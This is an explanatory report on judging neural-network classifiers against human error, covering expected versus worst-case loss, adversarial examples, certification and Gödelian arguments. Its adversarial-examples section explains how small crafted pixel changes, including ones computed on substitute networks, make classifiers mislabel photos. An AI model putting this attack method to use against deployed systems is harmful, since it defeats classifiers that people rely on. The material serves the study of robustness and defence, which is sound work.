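# Should machines be judged by human-level performance when humans also make errors?

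## What is the disagreement about?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photo and returns a label, such as "panda" or "container ship". Most current classifiers are neural networks. Developers train them by running the program on many labelled photos and adjusting its internal numbers until it gives the right labels, instead of writing the rules by hand. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten categories, the best ordinary classifier labels 99.5% of the test photos correctly, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). On ImageNet, a larger and harder collection, networks have matched or passed human performance, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026).

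The same kind of program can fail on a photo that people recognize easily. Researchers at the University of Iowa (2026) altered the pixels in a picture of a giant panda. People still see a panda, but the network labelled it a bubble. An adversarial example is an input, like this one, that somebody has altered or chosen on purpose to make a system fail.

Developers can harden a classifier by training it on altered photos, but this only partly helps and reduces accuracy elsewhere. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison correctly labels 93.6% of ordinary photos, but only 75.28% when attack software can change every pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Reznik and colleagues list a hardened ImageNet classifier whose accuracy drops from 79.7% to 62.3% when the software can change the values by 4 steps.

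Critics of neural networks conclude from such failures, and from theorems about training, that the networks are unreliable or not intelligent. Defenders answer that people make mistakes too, and that a machine should be judged by how often it errs on the inputs it actually receives, compared with humans. The two sides use different measures of error, and either argument is hard to assess without knowing both measures.

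### Two measures of error

An input is whatever the system receives on one occasion, such as a photo, a question or a sensor reading. The loss measures how wrong the output is on one input, and zero means correct. For a classifier, the simplest choice is a right-or-wrong loss, which is 0 for the right label and 1 for any other. For a system that estimates distances, the loss could be the error in metres.

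A system's data distribution is the probability of each input occurring where people use the system. A camera in a nature reserve takes many photos in daylight and few in fog, so daylight photos have a high probability in its data distribution.

Write L(x) for the loss on an input x, p(x) for the probability of that input, and X for a stated set of inputs. Then:

Expected loss = Σ p(x) · L(x), summed over all x in X

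Worst-case loss = sup L(x), over all x in X

The expected loss is the average loss, with each input weighted by its probability. (For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum.) The worst-case loss is the system's largest loss on any input in the set. "Sup" stands for supremum, the smallest number that no loss in the set exceeds, which for a finite set is the maximum. The second formula does not include the probabilities, so a failure on a one-in-a-billion input counts as much as a failure on an everyday one.

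The table gives invented figures for two classifiers on five kinds of panda photo, treating each kind as a single input.

| Input | Probability | Loss of classifier A | Loss of classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda in daylight | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| Panda at dusk | 0.250 | 0 | 1 |
| Panda half hidden by bamboo | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| Panda in fog | 0.049 | 0 | 1 |
| Panda with altered pixels | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |

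Classifier A fails only on the altered photo, so its expected loss is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. Classifier B also fails at dusk and in fog, so its expected loss is 0.250 + 0.049 + 0.001 = 0.300. With a right-or-wrong loss, the expected loss is the error rate, so A errs on one photo in a thousand and B on three in ten. Both have a worst-case loss of 1, so anyone who looked only at the worst case would have no reason to prefer A, which seems absurd for a wildlife camera.

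But suppose somebody deliberately sends altered photos until they make up half of all inputs. This change in the data distribution raises A's expected loss from 0.001 to 0.5, although the classifier is the same. A difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it later receives is called a distribution shift, and an error rate measured before the shift can be badly wrong after it.

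The gap between average and worst-case error also appears when errors are scored by size rather than as right or wrong, and when there is no attacker. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network to reproduce a wavy curve from 1,000 sample points. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much, because the network's curve was far from the true one in some narrow stretches.

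Computer scientists have long used both measures. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, gives the same two formulas for performance instead of loss, so the worst case is a minimum. Worst-case analysis is more common when researchers can analyse the program itself and the answer has to be perfect, while they usually report an average when they can only observe behaviour. Hernández-Orallo warns that researchers who choose the test problems for their own method can skew the probabilities so far that the "average" is really a best case.

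### What "bounded" has to mean

A classifier with a right-or-wrong loss has bounded error, because that loss never exceeds 1. The criticism that a neural network's error is not bounded is therefore false for such a classifier when stated that loosely. But this bound is worthless, because it holds just as well for a program that picks labels at random.

The criticism must therefore be that nobody can prove that the loss stays below some useful level on every input in a stated set. Such a proof is an every-input guarantee. For a system that measures distances, a useful level might be half a metre. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, keeping it below 1 on every input means making no errors, so the guarantee is very demanding.

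A demand for a guarantee is not definite until it states the set of inputs the guarantee must cover. The set could be all photos that differ from a given panda photo by at most 8 steps per pixel value. It could also be every possible arrangement of pixels, but most of these look like static and have no correct label, so it is unclear what the loss on them would be.

A missing guarantee is also different from a failure, since a network might be right on every input in some set without anybody being able to prove it. The panda photo is stronger evidence than a missing proof, because one known failure rules out a guarantee of correct labels for any set that contains that photo.

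### The exchange in four steps

With these terms the argument and the reply to it can be set out as follows.

1. Nobody can give an every-input guarantee for a neural network that learned its task from examples alone. (A mathematical claim.)
2. Therefore neural networks are unreliable, or they are not intelligent. (A claim about values and definitions.)
3. People have no every-input guarantee either. (An empirical claim.)
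4. Therefore the fair test of a machine is its error rate on real data, compared with that of people. (A claim about values.)

The human-error reply is the move from people's failures to the conclusion that failing on some inputs cannot disqualify a machine.

Berner and colleagues proved that, for certain classes of networks, any method that must recover every member of the class from samples, with a small error on every input, needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the size of the input and the depth of the network. They noted that a training method might still reach high accuracy everywhere on a narrower class of problems, if developers can build knowledge of that class into the method. Some other kinds of function do not present this difficulty. For example, enough samples determine a polynomial in one variable exactly. The theorem therefore does not prove that every trained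 network has large errors somewhere, but researchers have observed such errors in some networks, as in the panda example.

A theorem that a system lacks a guarantee shows that the system is unreliable only if reliability requires a guarantee, and whether it does depends on the use. Berner and colleagues think a small average error is not enough for several uses, including face recognition for identity checks, the numerical solution of equations in the sciences, and any use with a distribution shift. They do not list wildlife cameras. The conclusion that the system is not intelligent needs a different extra premise, a definition of intelligence that excludes anything without a guarantee. Critics often treat the two conclusions as one, though someone could easily accept one and reject the other.

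People clearly fail on some inputs, but it takes experiments to find out how often they fail and whether they fail on the inputs that machines get wrong.

The final step contains two separate decisions, to judge by an average over real data and to take people as the yardstick, and neither requires the other. A bank could judge a fraud filter by its error rate and compare it only with last year's filter. The blog post *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022) takes human drivers as the yardstick but rejects the usual benchmark averages as a way of comparing machines with them. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, as the post assumes, that is one fatal decision in 10 billion, whereas the best programs for reading handwritten digits, an easy task, err about once in a thousand. The estimate is rough, and one commenter objected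 that very few driving decisions are matters of life and death.

The post describes the drivers' record as worst-case performance. In this report's terms, it is an expected loss, where a death counts as 1 and everything else counts as 0. Part of the apparent disagreement over averages and worst cases is about which errors to count and how heavily to weight them.

### A recurring exchange

The exchange has no single originator. Alan Turing answered a mathematical objection to machine intelligence in much this way in 1950, and the critics' side is also old. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a blog post from June 2025, reviews some 60 years of claims about the fundamental limits of neural networks. In the late 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer cannot represent "exactly one of these two is true". From the 1990s to the mid-2010s,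 statistical learning theorists argued that neural networks are hard to learn in the worst case. According to the post, critics who make these arguments grant that the networks do impressive things in practice, point to a failure in theory or in a toy problem, and infer that the practical success is an illusion.

That post was a response to a paper by researchers at Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* reported that language models (neural networks that produce text) fail completely on certain puzzles once the puzzles are large enough. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. The shortest solution for ten discs takes 1,023 moves. The blogger replied that he almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 moves without an error either, and would write a program to do it instead.

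Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, put this reply first among the rebuttals to the Apple paper that he listed in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. He answered, "We have every right to expect machines to do things we can't," and pointed out that calculators do not make arithmetical errors. Earlier, when Marcus published questions that had tripped up GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, a blogger responded in *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling* by putting the same questions to a five-year-old.

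The debate became more formal in February 2026, when Nature published a comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They argued that it does, given "fair comparisons" free of "anthropocentric biases" (quoted in Daily Nous). According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they weighed increasingly demanding evidence, from adequate conversation to expert problem solving, as one would when judging a person's general intelligence. Marcus's *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argued in response that good performance on tasks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence.

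These disputes differ in some ways from the one about classifiers. The Apple paper rests on observed failures rather than a theorem, and the Nature comment concerns intelligence more than safety. But they all involve an appeal to human performance as the standard a machine has to meet.

### Do people judge machines by human performance, and should they?

The question in the title has two readings. The first is whether researchers, companies and regulators use human performance as the standard, and the second is what the standard should be.

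In research, comparing machines with humans is less universal than the debate suggests. Hernández-Orallo sorted tests of behaviour into those that use human judges or opponents, those that use a fixed or generated set of problems, and those that match systems against each other, as in computer chess. In 2016 he found that tests with human judges or opponents were unusual outside the Turing test and its variants. ImageNet researchers do compare networks with people, but Bunzel compares hardened classifiers with ordinary ones to find out what is lost by hardening them.

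Facts about practice cannot settle what the standard should be. Marcus argues in *Humans versus Machines* that the goal is not to recreate human beings, since nobody wants a machine that lies. A reader commenting on *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* argued instead that human intelligence is the natural reference point because it is the most general kind we know of. The reader said that demanding more of a machine before calling it intelligent is a double standard that would deny general intelligence to people as well.

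The two may disagree less than they seem to. The reader asks when a machine deserves to be called intelligent, while much of what Marcus says is about what makes a machine worth relying on. Two slips in writing out 1,023 moves are no evidence that a person lacks intelligence, but they are a good reason to give the job to a program that makes none.

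## Why can a trained neural network not promise a small error on every input?

Training gives a network the correct outputs for a finite set of inputs, and the network has to estimate the rest. A theorem by Berner and colleagues shows how many training examples would be needed to guarantee a small error on every input. Even for quite small networks, that number is impractically large.

### How many samples a guarantee needs

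A learner tries to approximate an unknown function u, which takes d numbers between 0 and 1 and returns one number. The learner can ask for the exact value of u at m points, and can choose each point based on the earlier answers. It then produces its own function. The loss at an input is the distance between the two functions' values there.

The learner also knows that u is a neural network of a known shape, made of ReLU (rectified linear unit) units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by coefficients, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network has L layers of at most 3d units each, and no coefficient is larger than c.

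Suppose some method keeps the worst-case loss at or below 1/1024 for every u of this kind. Berner and colleagues prove that the method needs at least this many samples:

m ≥ 2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

Berner and Grohs, in *Robustness and Accuracy of Deep Learning Algorithms*, describe a network with fewer than 15,000 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. It would need more samples than there are atoms in the observable universe to reach a worst-case loss of 0.001. The network has 15 input dimensions, a coefficient bound of 2 and 7 layers, so the formula gives 2^120 · 45^75 samples, or about 10^160. The usual estimate for the number of atoms is around 10^80.

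A learner needs far fewer samples if it only has to keep the average squared error small. Standard results in statistical learning theory show that the number needed is polynomial in d. Doubling d multiplies a polynomial such as d³ by 8, but it more than squares the bound above.

Berner and colleagues also show that a crude method, which assigns each small region the value of a sample from it, succeeds with a number of samples exponential in d, so the exponential growth is not just an artefact of a pessimistic proof. There is a gap between the two bounds, and the researchers suspect that both can be improved.

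### A bump between the samples

The proof uses the fact that networks of the stated shape can represent a function that is zero everywhere except for one narrow bump, which can be anywhere. If all of a learner's samples miss the bump, every sampled value is zero, just as it would be if there were no bump.

A learner can easily miss a narrow bump in the function it is trying to learn. If there are 10 input dimensions and each axis is divided into ten parts of width 0.1, there are 10^10, or 10 billion, boxes in which a bump of that width could sit. A million samples fall into at most a million boxes, so at least 99.99% of the boxes contain no sample. If the learner answers "zero everywhere" and one of the empty boxes holds a bump of height 1, the worst-case loss is 1. But the bump occupies one ten-billionth of the space, so if all inputs are equally probable, it adds at most one ten-billionth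 to the average error. A developer who measured only the average would think the result nearly perfect.

Choosing the sample points cleverly doesn't help much, because an answer of zero rules out only one box, whereas a good question in a game of twenty questions rules out half of the remaining candidates. Choosing the points at random doesn't help either. When there are few samples compared with boxes, at least half of the possible bumps lie in boxes with no samples, so a method that does well on one bump must do badly on many others.

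Depth matters because a bump of a given height can be narrow only if its sides are steep. Each added layer lets a network build steeper sides, because it can multiply differences that earlier layers have enlarged. In the 15-dimensional example, the formula gives about 47 billion distinguishable positions along each axis, and 47 billion to the 15th power is roughly 10^160.

This argument applies to any learner that receives only samples, whether or not it is a neural network. A statistician given a million zeros could not find the bump either. In the theorem, the neural network is the target to be learned. The class of possible targets is so rich that samples are not enough to distinguish its members, so critics who cite the result as a defect of neural networks as learners are mistaken.

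Real training runs can behave this way too. In the wavy-curve example, the network's largest error was nearly 70 times its average. Berner and colleagues also ran a much larger test. They generated 80 "teacher" networks with random coefficients, 40 for one-dimensional inputs and 40 for three-dimensional inputs, and trained "student" networks on between 100 and 100,000 of each teacher's outputs, for 8,640 runs in all. The largest errors stayed clearly above the average ones. With one-dimensional inputs, the largest errors seemed to stop shrinking at a level that might be too high for some uses. In a run with 100 samples, the largest error was about eleven times the average because no sample had hit a spike in the teacher's output, much as in the proof.

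### What the theorem leaves open

The result depends on what the target might be. Like the polynomials in one variable mentioned earlier, polynomials in many variables can be recovered exactly if they have few terms. Berner and Grohs contrast their small network with a space of polynomials that has as many free numbers but would need only 15,000 samples for zero error.

Polynomials also show how built-in knowledge of the target could help. If a developer knew that a polynomial came close to u, she could fit the polynomial and then write it as a neural network. But Berner and colleagues point out that this would fix most of the network's coefficients in advance, which is very different from how developers train networks now.

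The theorem also describes a worst case in two senses, because it considers the largest loss over all inputs and the hardest function in the class. Every method fails on at least one function u, but Berner and colleagues leave open whether failure is typical. They prove the result only for plain ReLU networks and leave to future work convolutional networks, which dominate older image recognition, and transformers, which underlie language models. The discussion of error rates below covers other proofs that language models must err.

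These limits matter for animal photos because nobody believes that the correct labelling of them is an arbitrary ReLU network with a spike hidden somewhere. A developer who could state precisely what is regular about the labelling might escape the bound. So far nobody can, and developers supply the regularity indirectly, through the design of the network and the choice of training photos.

### Adversarial examples

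In the theorem, the target has a bump that the learner misses. In the altered panda example from the previous section, the trained network has a bump that the correct labelling lacks, since a panda with slightly changed pixels is still a panda. This kind of error is just as hard to detect from samples, because a small enough region of wrong answers hardly changes the average loss on the training or test photos. Berner and colleagues see both errors as forms of one phenomenon, though their theorem covers only the missed bump.

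According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), two groups discovered the fault independently. Biggio and co-workers approached it as a security problem and looked for the smallest malicious change that would get an input past a classifier. Szegedy and co-workers found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and introduced the name "adversarial example".

The simplest explanation uses a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the results, and chooses a class by whether the total is above or below zero. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every value with a positive weight by a tiny amount and lower every value with a negative weight by the same amount, so that each change increases the total.

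Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1 by a weight of size 0.01, then adds the results. An attacker who changes every value by 0.01, which is hardly visible, can choose the directions so that the total moves by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the total by only about 0.04. The attacker's effect is larger by a factor of the square root of the number of values, here about 390, so this advantage grows with the resolution of the image.

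Most deep networks behave almost linearly for very small changes to the input, so an attacker can use the same method on them. In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin applied such an attack to an 18-layer network trained on over a million photos. The network correctly labelled a photo of a peacock, but after changes too small to notice, it labelled the photo "scorpion". The same software could also produce the label "Rottweiler" or "toaster". An attacker who cannot inspect the network can estimate the necessary changes from its outputs, or compute them on a substitute network, because a change that fools one network often fools others.

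Random noise almost never changes an input in the direction that causes an error, so a classifier can pass millions of noisy tests and still fail on a photo that an attacker has altered much less. Brau and colleagues note that adversarial changes are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. That rarity is more reassuring for a wildlife camera than for a system that somebody has a reason to fool.

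Adversarial training, the hardening method from the previous section, searches for the most damaging small change to each training photo. The search may miss the worst one, so even a perfect score against the changes it finds does not prove that the network can withstand others. According to Brau and colleagues, researchers have repeatedly proposed such empirical defences, and stronger or better-tuned attacks have then weakened them.

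### Stable networks that training does not find

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025) prove in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* that, for certain classification problems, there are networks that are both accurate and stable, meaning hard to fool. However, training a network of fixed size cannot find them.

The construction is easiest to follow when each input is a pair of numbers. The correct label depends only on the first number. As that number falls towards zero, it passes through thinner and thinner stripes labelled alternately 0 and 1. In the data, the second number happens to be exactly 0 for points in stripes with one label and a tiny positive value for points in stripes with the other, so the label can also be read from the second number.

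A small network can label points by the watermark instead of the stripes. It then labels every training and test point correctly, because the test points carry the same watermark. But a change just large enough to erase the watermark makes the network give the wrong label, even though the correct label has not changed. A network that followed the stripes would not have this weakness, but the output of a ReLU network of fixed size can change direction only a limited number of times along a line, so it cannot follow all the stripes once the data contain enough of them.

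Bastounis and colleagues prove that, with enough data, all of the following hold with high probability:

- Some network of the fixed size labels every training and test point correctly.
- Every network of that size fails on some of those points after a change smaller than any limit one cares to set in advance.
- Some network of another size is right on all of the points and on everything within a small distance of them.

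Adversarial training does not help in this setting, because any gain in stability at a fixed network size reduces accuracy. More data does not help either, because it only adds stripes. Letting the network's size depend on the data would solve the problem, but developers normally choose the size before training.

A second theorem in the same paper shows that better training software could not reliably find every network that exists. Computers work with rounded numbers, so the theorem covers algorithms that can read the training data to as many digits as needed but never exactly. For some training sets, a network with nearly the lowest possible training loss exists, but no such algorithm, even one that uses random choices, can compute the network's outputs on the training data with a probability of success better than one half.

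Bastounis and colleagues read their results as a barrier for deep learning as people now practise it. That seems too strong, because they built the classification problem for the purpose, and "enough data" means more points than a constant times the product of the layer sizes (each plus one), raised to the power 1.5. For ten hidden layers of 1,000 units, the product raised to that power is about 10^45, far more points than any data set has. The theorem does show that a perfect test score, together with a proof that a stable network exists, gives no assurance that training has found a stable one. The watermark is also a believable mechanism, because networks trained on photos may likewise learn features that go with the right label but that a slight change can destroy.

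### A low error rate can put errors close to almost everything

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) reports a case in which geometry alone is enough to produce small regions of error, regardless of where the samples fall or how the network is trained.

"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network trained to tell which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres have the same centre, radii of 1 and 1.3, and 500 dimensions. The network had two hidden layers and trained on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. Attack software then started from correctly classified points and moved along the sphere to find errors. On the inner sphere, it found one at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the two nearest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The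 network's errors were therefore too rare to appear in 20 million trials, but a typical point still had one close by.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable for any classifier, neural or not, that errs on some fraction of the inner sphere. In n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error can be at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and it grows very slowly as the error rate falls. The next table applies the formula.

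| Error rate on the inner sphere | Greatest average distance, 500 dimensions | Greatest average distance, 10,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.037 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 | 0.052 |

Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles their distance from other points, because in many dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. Errors are farthest from the other points when they are all gathered in a cap around a pole. But even a cap that holds only 1% of the surface of a 500-dimensional sphere reaches almost to the equator, where most of the other points are.

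The only way to avoid this is to make no errors at all, which is possible on this problem. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, in which each hidden unit squares its input. 500 coefficients determine its behaviour, and it classifies every point on both spheres correctly exactly when all of them lie between about 0.59 and 1. Anyone can check whether they do, so a guarantee for every input is possible here. The network met this condition when it was trained on an unlimited supply of fresh points.

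With only a million training points, however, the network had well over half of its coefficients out of range. It still made no errors on 20 million test points, because the wrong coefficients cancel out for a typical point. In another run, training started from a perfect solution. The average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the attack software could find errors again. Ordinary training reduces the average loss, and here it did so by moving the network away from a solution that was correct on every input.

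Real images do not lie on spheres, so Gilmer and colleagues tested how well the argument applies to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They described a set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and was, on average, 6.59 away from a digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. An error rate of that size therefore does not force errors to be so close to real digits, and networks could be made harder to fool without becoming more accurate. Bastounis and colleagues surveyed a dozen theorems on instability, each with its own assumptions about the classifier or the data. They concluded that the theorems offer a plausible high-level explanation of what researchers observe, but that a gap remains between the proofs and practice.

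### What developers can certify today

Nobody can guarantee a small error on every photo, so researchers prove guarantees for much smaller sets of inputs. They take one photo and compute a radius, called a certificate, within which no change alters the network's label. They usually measure the size of a change by squaring the change in each pixel value, adding the squares and taking the square root, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

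One way to compute a certificate uses the network's Lipschitz constant K, the largest factor by which it can magnify any change in its input. A classifier gives each label a score and returns the label with the highest one. If the scores cannot change fast, a clear winner cannot lose its lead over a short distance. Brau and colleagues give the resulting radius:

radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · K)

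With scores of 2.0 and 1.5 and K = 1, the certificate is 0.5 / 1.41, or about 0.35. But nobody knows K exactly for an ordinary network. Multiplying together the most that each layer can magnify a change gives a safe upper limit, but usually one far too high to be useful. Ten layers that each magnify changes up to threefold give a limit of 3^10 = 59,049, which shrinks the certificate to almost zero. Designers of "Lipschitz-bounded" networks therefore build every layer so that it cannot magnify changes, which keeps K at 1 or below, and train the network to score the correct answer well above the others.

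The two main alternatives are complete verification and randomized smoothing. Complete verification translates the network into a system of constraints to determine whether any harmful change of a given size exists. For ReLU networks this problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and in practice verification is too slow for large networks. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote among the resulting labels. It works with any classifier, but it needs many runs of the network, and its guarantee holds only with a stated probability. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks currently give the best certificates for changes measured as described above.

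*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the following results for Lipschitz-bounded networks, the largest of which has two billion parameters. The last column gives the share of test photos that the network labels correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius.

| Test photos | Certified radius | Correct on unaltered photos | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
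| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The two ImageNet rows come from different networks, because training for a larger radius lowers accuracy on unaltered photos. The CIFAR-10 network was trained with extra, computer-generated photos. Without such photos, the certified share on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 rose from 61.4% for a 2021 method to 73.2% for one of Hu and colleagues' networks.

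The radii are small. A radius of 36/255 allows one colour value in one pixel to change by 36 steps out of 255. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photo, each value can change by about two thirds of a step. The attack in Bunzel's comparison could change every value by 8 steps, which is about twelve times as large a change as this radius allows. The hardened classifier's score of 75.28% was therefore measured against a much stronger attack, but a better attack could lower it because it comes from testing particular attacks. The 81.7% is proven, so no attack within the radius can lower it on the same photos.

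A certificate guarantees that a network's label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. If a network confidently mistakes a panda for a bubble, the certificate guarantees only that it will make the same mistake on every similar photo. To certify that the label was right, the system would need access to the correct answer while in use, and Brau and colleagues say that no current method comes close to this. That is why the table counts only photos whose correct label the testers already knew. The certified share is therefore an average over a test set, like an ordinary error rate, and a distribution shift can make it just as misleading.

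Certification has made the least progress with transformers, the networks that now draw the most interest. They rely on attention, an operation that multiplies parts of the input by one another and has no finite K. Researchers have designed substitutes with a finite K, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional image classifiers.

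## Does it answer the criticism to say that people fail too?

The reply that people fail too is much older than the theorems in the previous section. Alan Turing gave it in 1947 and 1950, against an argument that also began with a theorem about what machines cannot do.

### Turing's two replies

In the 1930s, logicians proved that no machine can correctly sort every formula of certain logical systems into provable and unprovable. A machine built to do this must leave some formulas unanswered if it never errs. In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, Turing considered the objection that a human mathematician would do better, because she could keep looking for new methods of proof until she reached a decision.

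Turing asked for fair play for the machine. An engineer could make it answer every time, but some answers would be wrong. Mathematicians blunder when they try new methods, and their colleagues overlook the mistakes and let them try again. Turing expected people not to treat the machine as leniently. Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes* gives his conclusion: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." He added that the relevant theorems leave open how much intelligence a machine might show if nobody claims it is infallible.

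Turing argued only that a test requiring perfection cannot detect intelligence in people or machines. Errors are not themselves a sign of intelligence, since a program that picks answers at random makes them without being intelligent.

He returned to the subject in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, under the heading "The Mathematical Objection". For any particular machine, a critic can construct a question that the machine answers wrongly or never answers. For example, the critic might describe the machine in full and ask whether a machine of that description will ever answer "yes" to anything. Turing replied that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of such limits. He granted that people get a genuine feeling of superiority when a machine fails, but thought they give wrong answers too often themselves to be justified in taking much pleasure in it. Each such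 question also shows the limits of only one machine, and another machine might answer it correctly.

Both replies concern whether a machine can think, not whether anyone should rely on one. The 1950 reply also extends easily to the bound on samples in the previous section, because that bound applies equally to people who have only samples.

### Lucas and Penrose: can a mathematician see what a machine cannot prove?

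The philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to supply the proof that Turing found missing in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). His argument rests on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931, which applies to any system of axioms and rules that a machine can follow and that is rich enough for basic arithmetic. For each such system, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when the system cannot prove it. If the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial, then it cannot prove G, so G is true.

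Lucas argued as follows:

1. Suppose that a mathematician's mind is a machine. Then some formal system proves exactly the arithmetical statements that she can establish.
2. That system has a sentence G, which it cannot prove if it is consistent.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. She can therefore establish something that the system cannot prove, so her mind is not that machine. The same goes for every other machine.

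The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that human understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate.

The mathematician Max Newman argued years before Lucas wrote that a machine can find G too, according to the discussion notes *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. He told the philosopher Michael Polanyi that a definite rule produces Gödel's sentences, so a machine can produce them, and that only experiment could settle whether machines can do anything radically new. Lucas answered this objection by saying that adding G to a machine's axioms makes it a new machine, with a new unprovable sentence.

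The third step is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true *if the system is consistent*, and the machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must know that the system is consistent. But by assumption the system matches everything she can establish, so she must know that her own mathematical reasoning never leads to a contradiction. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection in 1960, and it is hard to see how anyone could answer it. Even a logician as careful as Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic, only for Bertrand Russell to derive a contradiction from its axioms in 1902.

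Lucas answered that human contradictions are slips, which people correct once they notice them, while an inconsistent machine would prove anything. Penrose likewise set aside errors that mathematicians could correct. But nobody has shown that the statements left after all the corrections would be consistent, and a programmer could also give a machine a procedure for withdrawing statements. Lucas and Penrose compare a machine judged on every output with an idealized mathematician whose mistakes are ignored. Turing had complained of this unequal treatment in 1947.

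Pointing out that people make errors weakens the Gödelian argument that minds are not machines. That argument depends on a mathematician who is known to be consistent, and the record of human error is a good reason to doubt that there is one. The objection doesn't prove that minds are machines, so the question stays open, as Turing left it.

### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) prove a precise version of Turing's 1947 remark in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*. They define consistent reasoning as giving correct answers to all the different sentences that describe the same problem. They show that, for certain simple problems, a program that attempts this and always answers must be wrong infinitely often, although a more limited program can answer all the same problems correctly.

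In their main example, a patient called Jen needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, one delivering 1/10 of the dose per second and the other 1/2. The problem is to find how long she should spend on each to finish as soon as possible. She should use only the faster treatment, for 2 seconds. Changing the rates gives different problems. If both rates are 1/2, any split that adds up to 2 seconds is correct.

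There are many ways to state a rate. For example, 1/2 can be written as "1 divided by 2" or as a short computer program that prints closer and closer approximations to it, such as 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499. Turing defined computable numbers in terms of such programs in 1936. In the simplified argument below, the second rate is always 1/2 and only the first varies.

If every problem comes in exactly one wording, then only one wording describes the tie, where both rates are 1/2. A programmer can store that wording with a correct answer. For every other wording, the program computes approximations to the first rate until it is clear which treatment is faster, which always happens eventually because the rates differ. The program is therefore always right. If it receives some other wording of the tie, it may compute forever without answering, but it never gives a wrong answer.

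Suppose that a program accepts every wording and always answers. At some point it has to stop computing approximations and answer. An opponent who has its code can then state the first rate as another program, which runs a copy of the answering program on the very question in which the rate appears. This rate program prints 0.5 repeatedly while the copy is running. Once the copy has answered, the rate program prints a number very slightly below 0.5 if the answer relied mainly on the first treatment, and very slightly above 0.5 otherwise. Either way, the answer favours the slower treatment and is wrong. More time or memory doesn't help, because the rate departs from 0.5 only after the copy has answered.

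A third program accepts any wording, along with a time limit. If the approximations show within that limit which treatment is faster, it gives the answer with a proof. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", so it is never wrong. A long enough limit will produce an answer for any problem other than the tie. But no program can determine in advance, for every wording, whether an answer will ever come, so this one has to run until it finds an answer or reaches the limit.

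The paradox is more surprising than the familiar fact that any program which always answers must err on some questions about computer programs. Those questions are beyond every program, whereas a program can solve Jen's problems if each comes in only one wording. The program fails because it must both accept every wording and never abstain.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no second program can reliably detect the errors, even when it has a correct answer to compare with. A tie has many correct answers, so an answer that differs from the supplied one may still be right. Letting the checking program make random choices doesn't help, because it still cannot have a better than even chance of being right on every input. They conclude that a human-level machine could never be "almost sure" of its answers, but this overstates the result, because the limit applies to the worst input. A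 checker might still be right on 99.9% of the questions people actually ask.

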